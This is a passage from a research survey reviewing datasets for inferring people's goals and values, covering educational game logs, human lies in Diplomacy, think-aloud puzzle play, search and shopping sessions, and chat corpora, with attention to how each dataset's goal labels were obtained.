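Many games have no single score that every player tries to raise. In Minecraft, one player builds a castle while another digs for diamonds, and the rules favor neither. Even in a game with a fixed final objective, players may be able to choose what to do in the next half hour. For example, a player who has to solve a mystery can question the witnesses first or start in the laboratory.

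People also invent goals that aren't in the rules. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) cites Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of one grocery store's parking lot. Each visit would have looked like an ordinary shopping trip. A player's report of such a goal can be more or less useful depending on when researchers ask for it and what form it takes.

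### Crystal Island

Crystal Island is an educational game in which middle-school students investigate a disease outbreak at a research station. They question characters, read about microbes, test objects in a laboratory and submit a diagnosis. Researchers at North Carolina State University have used the game to study goal recognition since 2006, but they have defined "goal" in more than one way.

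In the early studies, researchers treated the next milestone a player reached as her goal. *Deep Learning-Based Goal Recognition in Open-Ended Digital Games* (Min, Ha and colleagues, 2014) used logs from 137 eighth graders and seven milestones, such as speaking with the camp's cook. The researchers labeled each action with the next milestone the student reached. The students reached 893 milestones, with an average of 86 actions before each. A neural network predicted the right milestone 62.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the previous best method and 26.6% for always guessing the most common milestone.

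These labels have the same weakness as the path endpoints in the traffic data, because a student who happens to talk to the cook gets the same label as one who set out to. In *Enhancing Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Games with Natural Language Player Reflections*, Gupta, Carpenter and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that players can reach milestones unintentionally and may not know that a milestone exists until they reach it.

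Gupta and colleagues also asked 156 students, up to five times per game, to write what they had learned and what they planned to do next. The 729 answers average about 20 words. One student planned "to collect more information" and then spoke with four characters. The researchers gave these reflections to the recognizer as evidence and kept the next milestone (now one of ten) as the label. The best accuracy was 57.9% with the reflections and 54.2% without them. A recognizer given only the milestones a student had already reached scored 50.7%, and one given only recent actions scored 37.4%, so much of the accuracy probably comes from the usual order of events in the game. A test of value inference could instead use the written plans as labels and hide them from the method, though many are too vague to score strictly.

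For *Robust Player Plan Recognition in Digital Games with Multi-Task Multi-Label Learning* (2022), Goslen, Carpenter and colleagues gave 144 eighth graders an in-game planning tool. Students chose a goal from a list of 20, such as "Explore Island", and attached the actions they meant to take. Because students recorded their plans before acting, the goal label was still correct if, for example, a student planned to test food but got distracted.

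The researchers grouped the goals into five categories and split each student's log at each use of the tool. They assumed that everything the student did until the next use served the plan then shown in the tool. This produced 385 sequences, or one for every 35 minutes of play, from sessions that averaged 95 minutes. Some students left finished plans in the tool. When the researchers removed 77 goals whose planned actions the student had already completed, the F1 score, averaged over the five categories, rose from 0.42 to 0.45.

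Kim, Goslen and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model-Based Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games*, reached 0.565 with the same students' data by training a language model to look for evidence both for and against each goal. They acknowledge that the labels are imperfect because students did not always know their goals in advance, strayed from them, and forgot to update their plans. Students could also list several goals at once, although a single action usually serves only one. If a student has listed "learn science content" and "collect data" and then opens a book, both labels apply to the reading, so a method that correctly names only the first loses credit for omitting the second.

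### Lies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centers. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so an offer of help may be deceptive. An observer can assume that every player wants to win but still not know whether Italy intends to keep the promise it just made to France.

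Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, recorded 17,289 messages from 12 games among players from the Diplomacy community. Senders marked each message as truthful or a lie when they sent it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. In one dialogue on the *Diplomacy* download page, Russia proposes an alliance to Turkey and agrees that both will stay out of the Black Sea. Russia marked both messages as lies, and Turkey believed both. In the last message, Russia apologizes for "stabbing" Turkey. An onlooker who labeled the opening messages from their text would probably have marked them as truthful.

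A label recorded when a message is sent is stronger evidence of intent than a later one because the sender doesn't yet know how the turn will end. Suppose Austria promises to support Italy and means it, then gets a better offer from Turkey and attacks Italy instead. Austria's original label is "truthful". After the game, the player may remember having planned the attack all along, and an observer who compares the promise with the moves will call it a lie. The opposite error can also happen when a liar loses the chance to attack and ends up keeping the promise.

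Other Diplomacy data contain labels of this weaker kind. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) released a dataset of alliances, half of which ended in betrayal. The label records only how the alliance ended, and the traitor may have been sincere until the final season. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 games from Meta. These games have no lie labels, so they had reviewers compare the sender's proposals with the sender's final orders, a method that can detect only lies about moves.

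A sender can label a message truthful and still intend it to mislead. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which repeated the procedure in games against Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero, notes that some top players deceive others without ever saying anything untrue. Labeling a message a lie also doesn't establish what the sender hoped to gain.

Only 842 of the messages, or 4.9%, are lies. A program that calls every message truthful is right 95.1% of the time and finds none of them. Researchers therefore often report macro F1, the average of the F1 score for lies and the F1 score for truthful messages. The program that always answers "truthful" gets

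(0 + 2 × 0.951 × 1 ÷ (0.951 + 1)) ÷ 2 = 0.49.

Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) report a best score of 0.60 in *PU-Lie*, a modest gain over 0.49. Three of the six other models they tested scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

As with sarcasm, false accusations are common when lies are rare. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested detectors on 1,000 messages that included 80 lies. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled 45.5% of the messages as lies, and 9.5% of its accusations were correct. Random accusations would have been correct 8% of the time. The researchers' own detector combined the wording of a message with Cicero's estimates of what each side stood to gain or lose if the recipient trusted the offer. It detected 19 of the 80 lies and made one false accusation. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 proposed no identifiable move, so Cicero could not make these estimates for them.

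Anyone who uses the data should check what the labels mean. Kuwar and colleagues describe `true` as meaning a lie. In the sample dialogue, however, nine of the eleven sender labels are `true`, which would be very unlikely if it meant lying, and the two marked `false` are Russia's treacherous overtures. A tester who reversed the labels would give high scores to a method that got nearly every intention wrong. As with CaSiNo, testers should also keep related records together when splitting the data, in this case by putting each game entirely in one split.

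The ConvoKit library hosts the data, and the University of Maryland offers it in another format. The download page gives no licence, and the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists the licence as unknown.

### When players must first discover the goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle-like video games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recruited paid participants online, told them that the goal of each game was unknown, and asked them to say whatever they were thinking as they played. A reminder appeared on the screen after about ten seconds of silence. The dataset contains 144 completed playthroughs of 25 games by 64 people. Its 136,876 actions, about 950 per playthrough, are aligned with the recorded speech.

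The researchers labeled 47.2% of players' actions as pursuing a goal, 9.1% as gathering information, and 28.4% as both. One participant tried to connect two shapes while saying they would "try and see what happens". Another clicked on unfamiliar purple objects just to find out what they were. A method that treats every action as a step toward winning will misinterpret such clicks.

A method also has to let the goal change. Suppose a player heads for an exit, discovers that it is locked, and turns toward a key. Suppose also that each step toward either goal is twice as likely if she wants that goal as if she wants the other. A method that starts with even odds and assumes one fixed goal will need 20 steps toward the key to cancel 20 steps toward the exit. If the method allows a 5% chance that she switches between the two goals before each step, it will rate the key as more likely after three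 steps toward it. But the probability it gives the exit will never rise above about 95%, no matter how long she walks toward it.

The player's goal can also differ from the game's. One participant thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, and gave up the idea after trying it. A method that inferred she wanted to go through the pipe would have been right, even though the pipe did not exist. The winning condition in the game's code is a fair label for the player's goal only once the player has found it. Liu and colleagues count 57 occasions on which a player had not determined the goal of a level. On 36 of them, the player had at least one candidate in mind. On the other 21, the best answer is that the player doesn't know yet, which a recognizer that must choose from a list of winning conditions cannot give.

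A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced the purpose labels from the players' speech and actions. One of the researchers checked 30 segments and found no errors. If one label in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about 4% of the time, so the check makes frequent errors unlikely but doesn't rule out occasional ones. For a stricter test, researchers can take the goals directly from the transcripts and give the inference method only the actions, though thinking aloud may change how people play.

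Liu and colleagues kept only completed games, so the data exclude players who pursued the wrong goal until their hour ran out. Those recordings would be especially useful for testing whether a method can distinguish a player's goal from the game's goal. The data are available on the project's website, and the paper states no licence.

### Goals as programs

Davidson and colleagues let people make up their own goals. Participants entered a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and proposed a single-player game that could be scored. The researchers translated the 98 games by hand into short programs. Each program takes a record of someone's behavior in the room and returns a score, so it is a reward function based on the participant's own description of the game. The researchers concede that the translation probably loses something.

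In one game, the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Whether a throw counts depends on what happened earlier, so an IRL method that scores each action by the current positions of the objects could not represent this goal unless it also tracked whether the player had left the rug.

The games also show how hard it is to list candidate goals in advance. Davidson and colleagues broke the programs into 126 kinds of building block. The five most common accounted for almost half of all uses, but 63 appeared only once. A list based on the popular games would cover many goals but miss the unusual ones.

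The weakness of this dataset is that the recorded behavior may not show participants pursuing the goals of their games. The researchers recorded everything participants did in the room, but the task was to propose a game, not to win it. A participant who picked up a ball may have been testing whether it bounced. Running the program for her game on her own recording would give a score, but a low score might only mean that she wasn't playing. If researchers asked participants to confirm the programs and then play their own games, they would have both precise goals and behavior aimed at achieving them.

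### Goal text written after the game

Far larger gameplay collections exist, but few include any statements from players about their goals. *GameHorizon Suite* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection with detailed goal text. In it, 100 experienced players recorded 5,000 hours of 21 games, including Minecraft and Cyberpunk 2077, with every keystroke and mouse movement. A vision-language model then wrote 6.18 million descriptions of the play, of which 189,158 are called "goals".

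The model wrote each goal from video frames, the player's inputs and its own descriptions of the shorter steps, so the goals are attributed to players based only on their play. Each goal also had to last between one and two minutes, so a player who spent ten minutes gathering materials for a house would be assigned at least five goals.

Wang, Yin and colleagues compare their data with earlier collections, most of which have less text or none. MineRL has human actions in Minecraft without any goal descriptions. Open-P2P has one instruction every few minutes. VPT uses Minecraft videos from the web, and a model inferred the keystrokes, so even the actions are estimates. To make recordings like these suitable for testing value inference, researchers could interrupt a small sample of players, ask what they are trying to do, and compare the answers with the generated text.

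| Dataset | Size | Participants | Source of the goal label | Publication and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island, milestones | 893 milestones reached | 137 eighth graders | The next milestone reached | 2014; ask the makers |
| Crystal Island, reflections | 729 written reflections | 156 students aged 13 to 14 | The next milestone; the written plans could replace it | 2022; ask the makers |
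| Crystal Island, plans | 385 sequences | 144 eighth graders | The student's plan, made before acting | 2022; ask the makers |
| Diplomacy, lies | 17,289 messages from 12 games | Players from the Diplomacy community | The sender, on sending; the recipient's belief is recorded separately | ACL, 2020; ConvoKit and University of Maryland; licence unclear |
| Diplomacy, betrayals | Alliances, half ending in betrayal | Online players | How the alliance ended | 2016; public; ODC-By 1.0 licence |
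| ARC-AGI-3 think-aloud data | 144 completed games, 136,876 actions | 64 paid online participants | The player's speech during play; purposes labeled by a model | 2026; project website; no licence stated |
| Invented games (Davidson and colleagues) | 98 games | Online participants | The participant's description, translated into a program | 2024; ask the makers |
| GameHorizon-Data | 5,000 hours, 21 games | 100 experienced players | A vision-language model, afterwards | Tencent, 2026; release promised on GitHub |

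## Search, shopping and chat sessions with the user's own account

People who search, shop or chat online usually have a goal from their own lives, so their sessions are a more realistic test than assigned tasks or games. Search companies and online shops log much of what their users type and click but rarely ask them what they wanted. Researchers therefore set the task themselves, ask users to describe their goals, or have outsiders guess the goal from the log.

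### What a query leaves open

Three people could type "Johnny Depp v. Amber Heard" into a legal search engine for different reasons. One lawyer wants to cite the judgment. Another has a client who is suing for defamation and wants to know how the damages were worked out. A law student followed the trial on television and is curious. If all three click on the top result and read it for five minutes, the log will contain the same query and the same click for each of them.

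Later queries often clarify what a user meant by an earlier one. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (Chen, Dou and Mao, 2024) describes a user who searches for "Java", opens a page about the programming language, then searches for "Java Project" and opens a list of projects for beginners. The click and the second query rule out the island and the coffee as meanings of "Java", but they don't show whether she has homework, wants to change careers or is preparing a class.

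### Searches set in a laboratory

*An Intent Taxonomy of Legal Case Retrieval* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorts legal searches in China into five intents. A user may want a particular case, a legal classification of some conduct, the likely penalty, a point of procedure, or something interesting to read. The researchers gave search tasks to 36 people with legal qualifications, eight of them lawyers and the rest law students. Each person completed three tasks, which produced 108 sessions with 843 queries.

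The tasks suit a test of goal inference. In one example, a man stabs his father-in-law, regrets it when his wife comes home, and waits while she calls the police. The same facts come with four different questions, such as whether the act was intentional killing or intentional injury, and whether time under residential surveillance counts toward a prison term. A tester can hide the question and check whether a method can infer from the queries and clicks which of the four the participant had to answer. Words like "knife" won't identify the question because all four share the same facts, but words copied from the question will.

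Participants' behavior did differ with their intent. They sent an average of 9.0 queries per session when looking for a penalty and 4.6 when looking for a classification. Those who wanted a particular case spent 60% of their time on the results pages, compared with 42% for those who wanted to learn about a legal issue. But only nine people completed each task, so an accuracy figure for any one question would be very imprecise.

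Shao and colleagues left out searches driven by personal interest because they could hardly reproduce them in a laboratory, where participants wouldn't become curious about a trial just because they were told to. The omission matters because these searches made up 12.7% of the descriptions when 110 people in legal occupations described their most recent case search.

Three annotators with legal training also labeled about 600 sessions from a commercial search engine, using only the queries. They put one session in the interest category, compared with about 76 expected at the survey's rate. Shao and colleagues suggest that people may use ordinary web search when they are merely curious, which would explain some of the difference. The annotators may also have mistaken curiosity for another goal. They labeled 21% of the logged sessions as searches for a particular case, a goal that accounted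 for only 7% of the survey answers, and someone curious about a famous trial may type the same query as someone who needs that case.

The annotators' agreement barely reflected this problem. Their kappa was 0.62 on the survey answers and 0.58 on the logs, although only the survey answers described the reason for the search.

*Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes THUIR2016, THU-KDD and THUIR2018, three public collections of assigned searches on Chinese search engines. Together they contain 841 sessions on 24 topics. In THUIR2016 and THU-KDD, the number of sessions equals the number of participants times the number of topics, so apparently every participant searched every topic. A tester can therefore check whether a method identifies a goal in new people. The topics are easy to guess from the queries, so the test is harder if the method is given only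 the first query or only the clicks.

These collections also show why clicks are an unreliable sign of preference. People clicked more often on a result, and rated it more useful, when a similar but clearly worse result appeared nearby. The worse result multiplied the odds of a click by 1.2 to 2.4, depending on the collection. A method that treats clicks as a direct measure of preference would infer that people wanted the better result more, even though the assigned task was the same.

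### People who annotate their own searches

For *Towards a Better Understanding of Query Reformulation Behavior in Web Search* (2021), Chen, Mao and colleagues recorded searches that people chose for themselves. Participants installed a browser extension and searched as usual for about a month. The resulting dataset, TianGong-Qref, contains 12,752 queries in 5,958 sessions from 43 people.

Participants reviewed their own queries, grouped them by intent and could delete any they wanted to keep private. For each group, they rated how much interest or a task had driven the search and how specific their intent had been. For each query, they gave a reason for moving on or stopping, such as having found enough, finding nothing useful or becoming interested in something else. The researchers deleted anything a participant had not reviewed within two days, because the participant's memory of it might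 have faded.

The dataset includes the searches that the legal study could not produce. Sessions driven by interest averaged 1.7 queries, compared with 2.8 for sessions driven by a task. Clicks on the popular searches that the engine displays accounted for 15% of new queries in interest-driven sessions and 5% in task-driven sessions.

In TianGong-Qref, users decided which of their own queries belonged together. Shao and colleagues instead started a new session whenever a user had been inactive for 30 minutes, a common rule that splits a hotel search in two if the user stops for lunch. A tester can use the TianGong-Qref grouping alone to check whether a method detects that a goal has changed or that an old one has resumed.

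The study has no question where participants write down what they were trying to find out or do. The labels record when two queries served the same intent and whether that intent came from an interest or a task, but not what the intent was.

TianGong-SS-FSD has the same gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe it in *Pilot Task* as a month of daily search logs from 30 people, with their explicit feedback. Chen, Dou and Mao used 994 of its sessions, for which users had rated their satisfaction with the whole session.

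Two reformatted copies of search sessions on Hugging Face show the difference between laboratory and field data. The laboratory record includes the assigned task, which was to find an icebreaker game for about ten people, and a satisfaction score of 5 for the query. The field record has a satisfaction score of 4, but only the number 1 where the task should be. The user had searched for a Chinese delivery company, and one of the results was a page for tracking parcels. She was probably waiting for a parcel, but someone who wanted to complain about a late delivery or apply for a job at the company could have typed the same query. This copy also gives the session length as 84 milliseconds, which presumably should be seconds, so the original data is a better basis for tests.

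### Labels that outsiders add to logs

Paying people to interpret an existing log is much cheaper than collecting users' own accounts. For *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction* (2018), annotators replayed 601 sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu and rated each user's satisfaction from 0 to 3. The paper acknowledges that asking the users would have been the most accurate method.

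A dataset can also contain labels from both users and outsiders. *Overview of the NTCIR-17 Session Search (SS-2) Task* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that combines TianGong-Qref and TianGong-SS-FSD with a new field study, in which 47 people recorded their searches and divided them into sessions. The data includes the users' own ratings of satisfaction and usefulness. But to score search systems, outside annotators rated 58,752 pairs of queries and documents according to "the possible intent behind the query". A document that met the user's need can get a low rating if the annotators had a different need in mind.

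The largest of these collections, TianGong-ST, contains 147,155 sessions from the Chinese search engine Sogou. Most of its relevance labels come from click models, which estimate how relevant each result was from users' clicks. Using those labels to test a method that interprets clicks would be circular. Raw logs, such as the one AOL released in 2006, don't include users' own accounts of what they wanted.

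### Satisfaction is not a goal

Many search datasets include satisfaction scores, which researchers often call the ground truth. They are ground truth for how well a search met the user's need, but they don't show what the need was. All three people who looked up the Depp trial could give their search 5 out of 5. The lawyer with the defamation client might give his a 2 if the page left out how the jury reached its figure, but that score wouldn't show that he had wanted to know about damages.

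Data on AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show above their results, have the same limit. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, collected two datasets. In the first, 31 participants worked on assigned search tasks and rated the overview after each query, for 554 queries in total. The second, SearchLog26, comes from a commercial search engine, where about 5,400 users rated the overviews for 6,589 queries on a five-point scale in a pop-up questionnaire. Users who said they were satisfied or dissatisfied also gave a reason.

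A reason for a rating is closer to a goal label than the rating alone. A user who complains that an overview is out of date evidently wanted recent information, but we still don't know what she meant to do with the overview.

Wang, Shi and colleagues show how hard it can be to interpret behavior without knowing the user's goal. In ordinary web search, researchers usually treat a page visit of more than 30 seconds as a sign that the page was useful and the user was satisfied. After an AI overview, a visit that long may mean that the overview failed and the user had to look elsewhere, or that it answered the question and made the user curious about a related one. Someone who knew the user's goal could often tell these cases apart.

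Predicting satisfaction is also difficult. The best method in the study predicted satisfaction from the query, the overview and the user's behavior. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings in SearchLog26, so they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

Satisfaction scores can help identify wrong inferences. If a method infers that a user wanted to buy a train ticket, but she never reached a page that sells tickets and reported being fully satisfied, the inference is probably wrong. A low score is less informative, because users who did have the inferred goal are often dissatisfied when they fail to reach it.

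### OPeRA: shoppers who explain their clicks

Shopping records usually show what people clicked on and bought but not why. For *OPERA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) paid regular Amazon customers in the United States to install a browser plugin and shop as they normally would for four weeks. They recruited 84 people through personal contacts, and 51 of them contributed at least one session. The full dataset, OPeRA, contains 692 sessions and 28,904 actions, each with a copy of the web page where it took place.

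After certain kinds of action, the plugin had an 8% chance of opening a pop-up that asked for an explanation. For example, after a click on a product in a list, the question was "Why did you click on this product?" The answers supply 604 rationales. Participants also completed a survey about their background, shopping habits and personality, and could take part in a 20-minute interview.

The record below has the fields that Wang, Lu and colleagues describe, but its contents are invented.

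| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action ID and time | A unique code; 19:42:07 |
| Action | Click |
| Target | `search_result.product_name`, a steel kettle for $34 |
| Page | HTML and screenshot of the results for "electric kettle" |
| Rationale | "The handle looks easy for my mother to hold" |
| Persona | Woman, 35–44, shops online every week, says she looks for the best value |

The rationale contains information that a method could not get from the click. The shopper answered before she knew how things would turn out, like the Diplomacy players who marked their lies as they sent them. Because the pop-ups appeared at random, the researchers could not choose only the actions that looked easy to explain.

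Only one action in 48 has an explanation in its rationale field. Asking about 8% of actions would have produced about 2,300 rationales, almost four times the actual number, if every action had been eligible and every shopper had answered. Some kinds of action may never have triggered a question, and some shoppers may have closed the pop-up. If people tended to close it when the true answer was embarrassing or they had no clear reason, the remaining answers make shopping look more deliberate than it was.

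The payment rules also affected the answers. Participants earned $5 for each week in which they completed a purchase session and gave at least two rationales. Each eligible action had an 8% chance of triggering a pop-up, so getting two took 25 eligible actions on average. Someone who wanted the $5 therefore had a reason to keep clicking, to type something into the box, and perhaps to buy something that week.

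Each rationale explains one action, and no pop-up includes a question about what the shopper came to the site to do. Some rationales, such as "The handle looks easy for my mother to hold", reveal a good deal about the larger goal, but others, such as "to see the reviews", don't. A tester who wants a goal for the whole session has to piece it together from what the shopper wrote.

The session boundaries make this harder. In OPeRA, Wang, Lu and colleagues started a new session after a gap of 78 minutes or whenever a shopper clicked to buy an item or add it to the cart. If someone shopping for a camping trip adds a tent to her cart and then looks for a sleeping bag, OPeRA splits her shopping into two sessions. A method that identifies the camping trip as the goal of both sessions would be correct.

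### Purchases that may not have happened

To protect participants' privacy, the plugin did not record checkout details, so the researchers inferred a purchase when someone clicked "proceed to checkout", "buy now" or the button that sets up a subscription. This means a shopper who went to the checkout to see the shipping cost and then left counts as a buyer.

The filtered version of OPeRA, which the researchers used to test language models, contains 527 sessions, 5,856 actions and 207 rationales. It keeps clicks and typed text and adds an action called "terminate" for sessions that ended without a purchase. It leaves out scrolling, which made up two-thirds of the full dataset. It also leaves out tab switches, moves between pages, clicks on empty parts of the page, and any use of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant.

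The reduced version of the dataset is easier for a model to process, but it leaves out almost two-thirds of the rationales. It also leaves out scrolling actions, which prompted the most useful question. After most actions, the plugin displayed a question about why the shopper had done something. After scrolling, it displayed "What are you looking for?", which comes closest to asking for a goal. The full version is therefore the better starting point for testers.

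The filtered version also treats some ambiguous behavior as if its meaning were clear. It counts adding an item to the cart as a purchase click, though many people do this to save the item for later. The instructions to the language models define "terminate" as the choice of a user who is dissatisfied with the results and doesn't want to buy anything. But a satisfied user can also leave without buying, for example if she only wanted to compare a price with a local store's.

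Wang, Lu and colleagues had four models from 2024 and 2025 predict each shopper's next action. GPT-4.1 did best, getting about 22% exactly right. In the test sessions, shoppers left without buying 40 times. GPT-4.1 predicted 5 of these exits, and two of the other models predicted none. The researchers suggest that models trained to complete tasks expect a shopper to buy something. If so, the models started with a wrong assumption about the shopper's goal and did not correct it after seeing the clicks.

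The experiment provides little evidence about whether the rationales help. When the models already had no information about the shopper's persona, removing the rationales as well lowered the accuracy of two models and raised that of the other two, although the researchers conclude that removing them consistently made predictions worse. GPT-4.1 predicted about seven fewer of the 902 actions correctly. The data contained so few rationales that a large effect would have been surprising.

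### Rationales written by a model

Training a model to imitate shoppers requires far more than 207 explanations, so later work has used a language model to write the missing ones. The language model is given the page and the action, and it generates a reason that would explain the action. These rationales can be useful for training, because a model that produces some reasoning before it acts may predict actions better.

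These rationales cannot serve as ground truth, because the language model had access only to the behavior that the method under test has to interpret, not to the shopper's reasons. For the woman who clicked on the kettle, the model would be given a moderate price and a persona that looks for the best value, and would probably write that she wanted good value for money. A method would then get full marks for giving the same answer and none for correctly inferring that the kettle was for her mother.

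If a model wrote every missing rationale in the filtered version, only 3.5% of the rationales would come from shoppers. A method could then agree with 96.5% of the rationales and still disagree with every one that a shopper wrote.

Keeping only the model-written explanations that lead to a correct prediction doesn't help much. For their satisfaction data, Wang, Shi and colleagues had a strong language model interpret each action as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. They kept its interpretations only when its overall score matched the user's rating, then took a majority vote among those. This filter removes some bad explanations, but with only five possible ratings, a model can easily reach the right score for the wrong reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too, since a wrong account of someone's wishes can predict their behavior perfectly.

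Researchers should test the quality of model-written rationales before using them. They can hide the 604 human answers from the model, have it explain the same actions, and measure how often its explanations agree with the human ones. The result would apply only to the kinds of action that shoppers were asked about and chose to explain. Datasets should still label model-written rationales so that testers can leave them out.

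### Chat logs and the purpose behind a request

Chat logs usually record what a user asks for, but they may not record why, so they don't always supply a label for the user's goal. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to shorten a cover letter for a nursing job. A method that names this request has only summarized the text. The user may want the job, need to show an employment office that she has applied for something, or be helping a friend. Unless she mentions her purpose in the conversation, the log can't establish which it is.

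The best-known public chat logs include no statement of the user's goal apart from the conversation itself. WildChat, released in 2024, contains a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who agreed to have their data collected in return for free access. LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 language models, collected on the Vicuna demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. ShareChat, from 2025, contains about 140,000 conversations that users had with five chatbots and made public through share links.

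Annotators or models infer what people wanted in these conversations from the text itself. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, a program grouped users' messages from a sample of 100,000 conversations by similarity, and GPT-4 then described each group. These descriptions help show what people ask chatbots to do. As labels for testing value inference, however, they have the same weakness as PIE's pedestrian labels, no matter how many conversations the dataset contains, because the labeler and the method being tested use the same evidence.

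Datasets that include a separate account of the session from the user are much smaller. In the User Reported Scenarios dataset (URS), published in 2024, 712 people from 23 countries reported 1,846 uses of chatbots. Its intent categories, such as asking for advice or solving a professional problem, are broad. Recovering the category shows what kind of help someone wanted, but not why they needed it.

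ESConv, published in 2021, comes closer to recording what people needed. It contains more than a thousand conversations between people with a personal problem and trained volunteers or workers. Before each conversation, the person seeking help filled in a form with the type of problem, their main emotion and a description of the situation in their own words. A tester can hide the form and have a method infer its contents from the chat. But people often repeat what they wrote on the form in their first few messages, and a description of a problem doesn't show whether the person wanted a solution, reassurance or just someone to listen.

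MultiWOZ, published in 2018, contains about 10,000 conversations in which the customer's goal is certain. They cover hotels, restaurants, trains and other services in Cambridge, England. One crowd worker played the customer and received a written goal, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the city center, while another played the clerk. Some customers were also given instructions for what to do if a booking failed, so the data include labeled changes of plan. However, the goals were assigned, like those in the computer task logs.

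A dataset with the strengths of all these collections would not be hard to design. Although none of the collections described here does so, a chat service could ask a random sample of users, before their first message, what they hope to get done in the session and why, and store the answers separately from the conversations.

| Dataset | Size | Participants | Source of the label | Publication and access |
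|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal case searches | 108 sessions, 843 queries | 36 people with legal qualifications | Assigned question | 2023; the makers promised a release, so ask them |
| THUIR2016, THU-KDD, THUIR2018 | 841 sessions, 24 topics | 25, 50 and 28 people | Assigned task; users rated usefulness | Public; ask the makers for terms |
| TianGong-Qref | 5,958 sessions, 12,752 queries | 43 people over one month | Users grouped their queries and gave reasons for changing them | 2021; Tsinghua University's website; ask for terms |
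| TianGong-SS-FSD | One month of searches | 30 people | Users' satisfaction; no goal text | Tsinghua University's website; ask for terms |
| TianGong-ST | 147,155 sessions | Sogou users | Click models; annotators for 2,000 sessions | 2019; Tsinghua University's website; ask for terms |
| SearchLog26 | 6,589 queries | About 5,400 users | Users' satisfaction and reasons for it | 2026; ask the makers |
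| OPeRA | 692 sessions, 28,904 actions, 604 rationales | 51 Amazon customers | Shoppers' reasons for single actions | 2025; Hugging Face; check the licence there |
| MultiWOZ | About 10,000 conversations | Crowd workers | Assigned goal | 2018; public on GitHub |
| ESConv | More than 1,000 conversations | Crowd workers seeking support | The person's own form, before the chat | 2021; public on GitHub; check the licence before commercial use |
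| URS | 1,846 reported uses | 712 people | Users' reports, in broad categories | 2024; public on GitHub |
| WildChat | 1 million conversations | Users of a free chatbot | None from the user | 2024; Hugging Face; ODC-BY licence |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | Visitors to two chatbot websites | None from the user | 2023; Hugging Face, after accepting a licence agreement |
| ShareChat | About 140,000 conversations | People who shared chats publicly | None from the user | 2025; ask the makers for current terms |

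## Data on long-term goals and personal values

Researchers can't establish a participant's values the way they establish short-term goals, by assigning the goal of a search, paying players to pursue the goal of a game, or asking a shopper about a click while she still remembers it. They can tell a participant to find a cheap flight, but they can't make her care about thrift for a week. If they pay her for thrifty choices, she may be thrifty only for the money. They have to work with the values she already has, and their only evidence of those is what she says and does.

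A person's behavior usually fits several values. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh et al., 2026) describes someone who uses a spreadsheet to see whether they can afford to move to another city and texts their partner about schools there. The goal is easy to name, but the person may want a stable home for a growing family or may want to leave a community where they no longer belong, and more data can't always show which. Opinions can also fit several values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang et al., 2026) reports that a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared about accurate, verifiable information, while the one from China wanted to prevent social harm and keep public order.

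A priority also has to last to count as a value. Researchers can check the goal of a search on the day it happens, but they can't tell from a week of recordings whether a priority will last longer than that.

### Statements inferred from emails and screens

Three systems developed mainly at Stanford University infer statements about people from their everyday computer use, and those people then judge whether the statements are right.

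*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write short statements about a user, such as that the user needs a suit for a friend's wedding. The system gives each statement a confidence score from 1 to 10 and revises old statements as new evidence arrives. In the main test, 18 people each gave the system their last 200 emails, then marked 30 statements as accurate or not, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. They marked 76% of the full system's statements as accurate. In a smaller trial with screen recordings from five people over five days, participants marked 79% as accurate.

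Neither figure measures how well the system infers goals or values, because the statements also cover other things. One participant "works on research related to civil and environmental engineering", another is annoyed by notifications from a website, and a third is unhappy with their job. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that accurate statements can be trivial to produce, and the two simpler versions scored 73% and 74%. The emails also included messages that other people had sent for their own purposes, and in one case the system treated a phishing email as a sign of the recipient's interests.

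The confidence scores were less well calibrated than Shaikh and colleagues claim. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the participant's verdict (1 for accurate, 0 for inaccurate). Lower is better. The email statements scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24) that a constant confidence of 76% would have scored. The statements from screen recordings scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would have scored. Most of the error came from too little confidence in statements that participants accepted. The top of the scale was more informative, since participants in the email test accepted every statement that had a confidence of 10.

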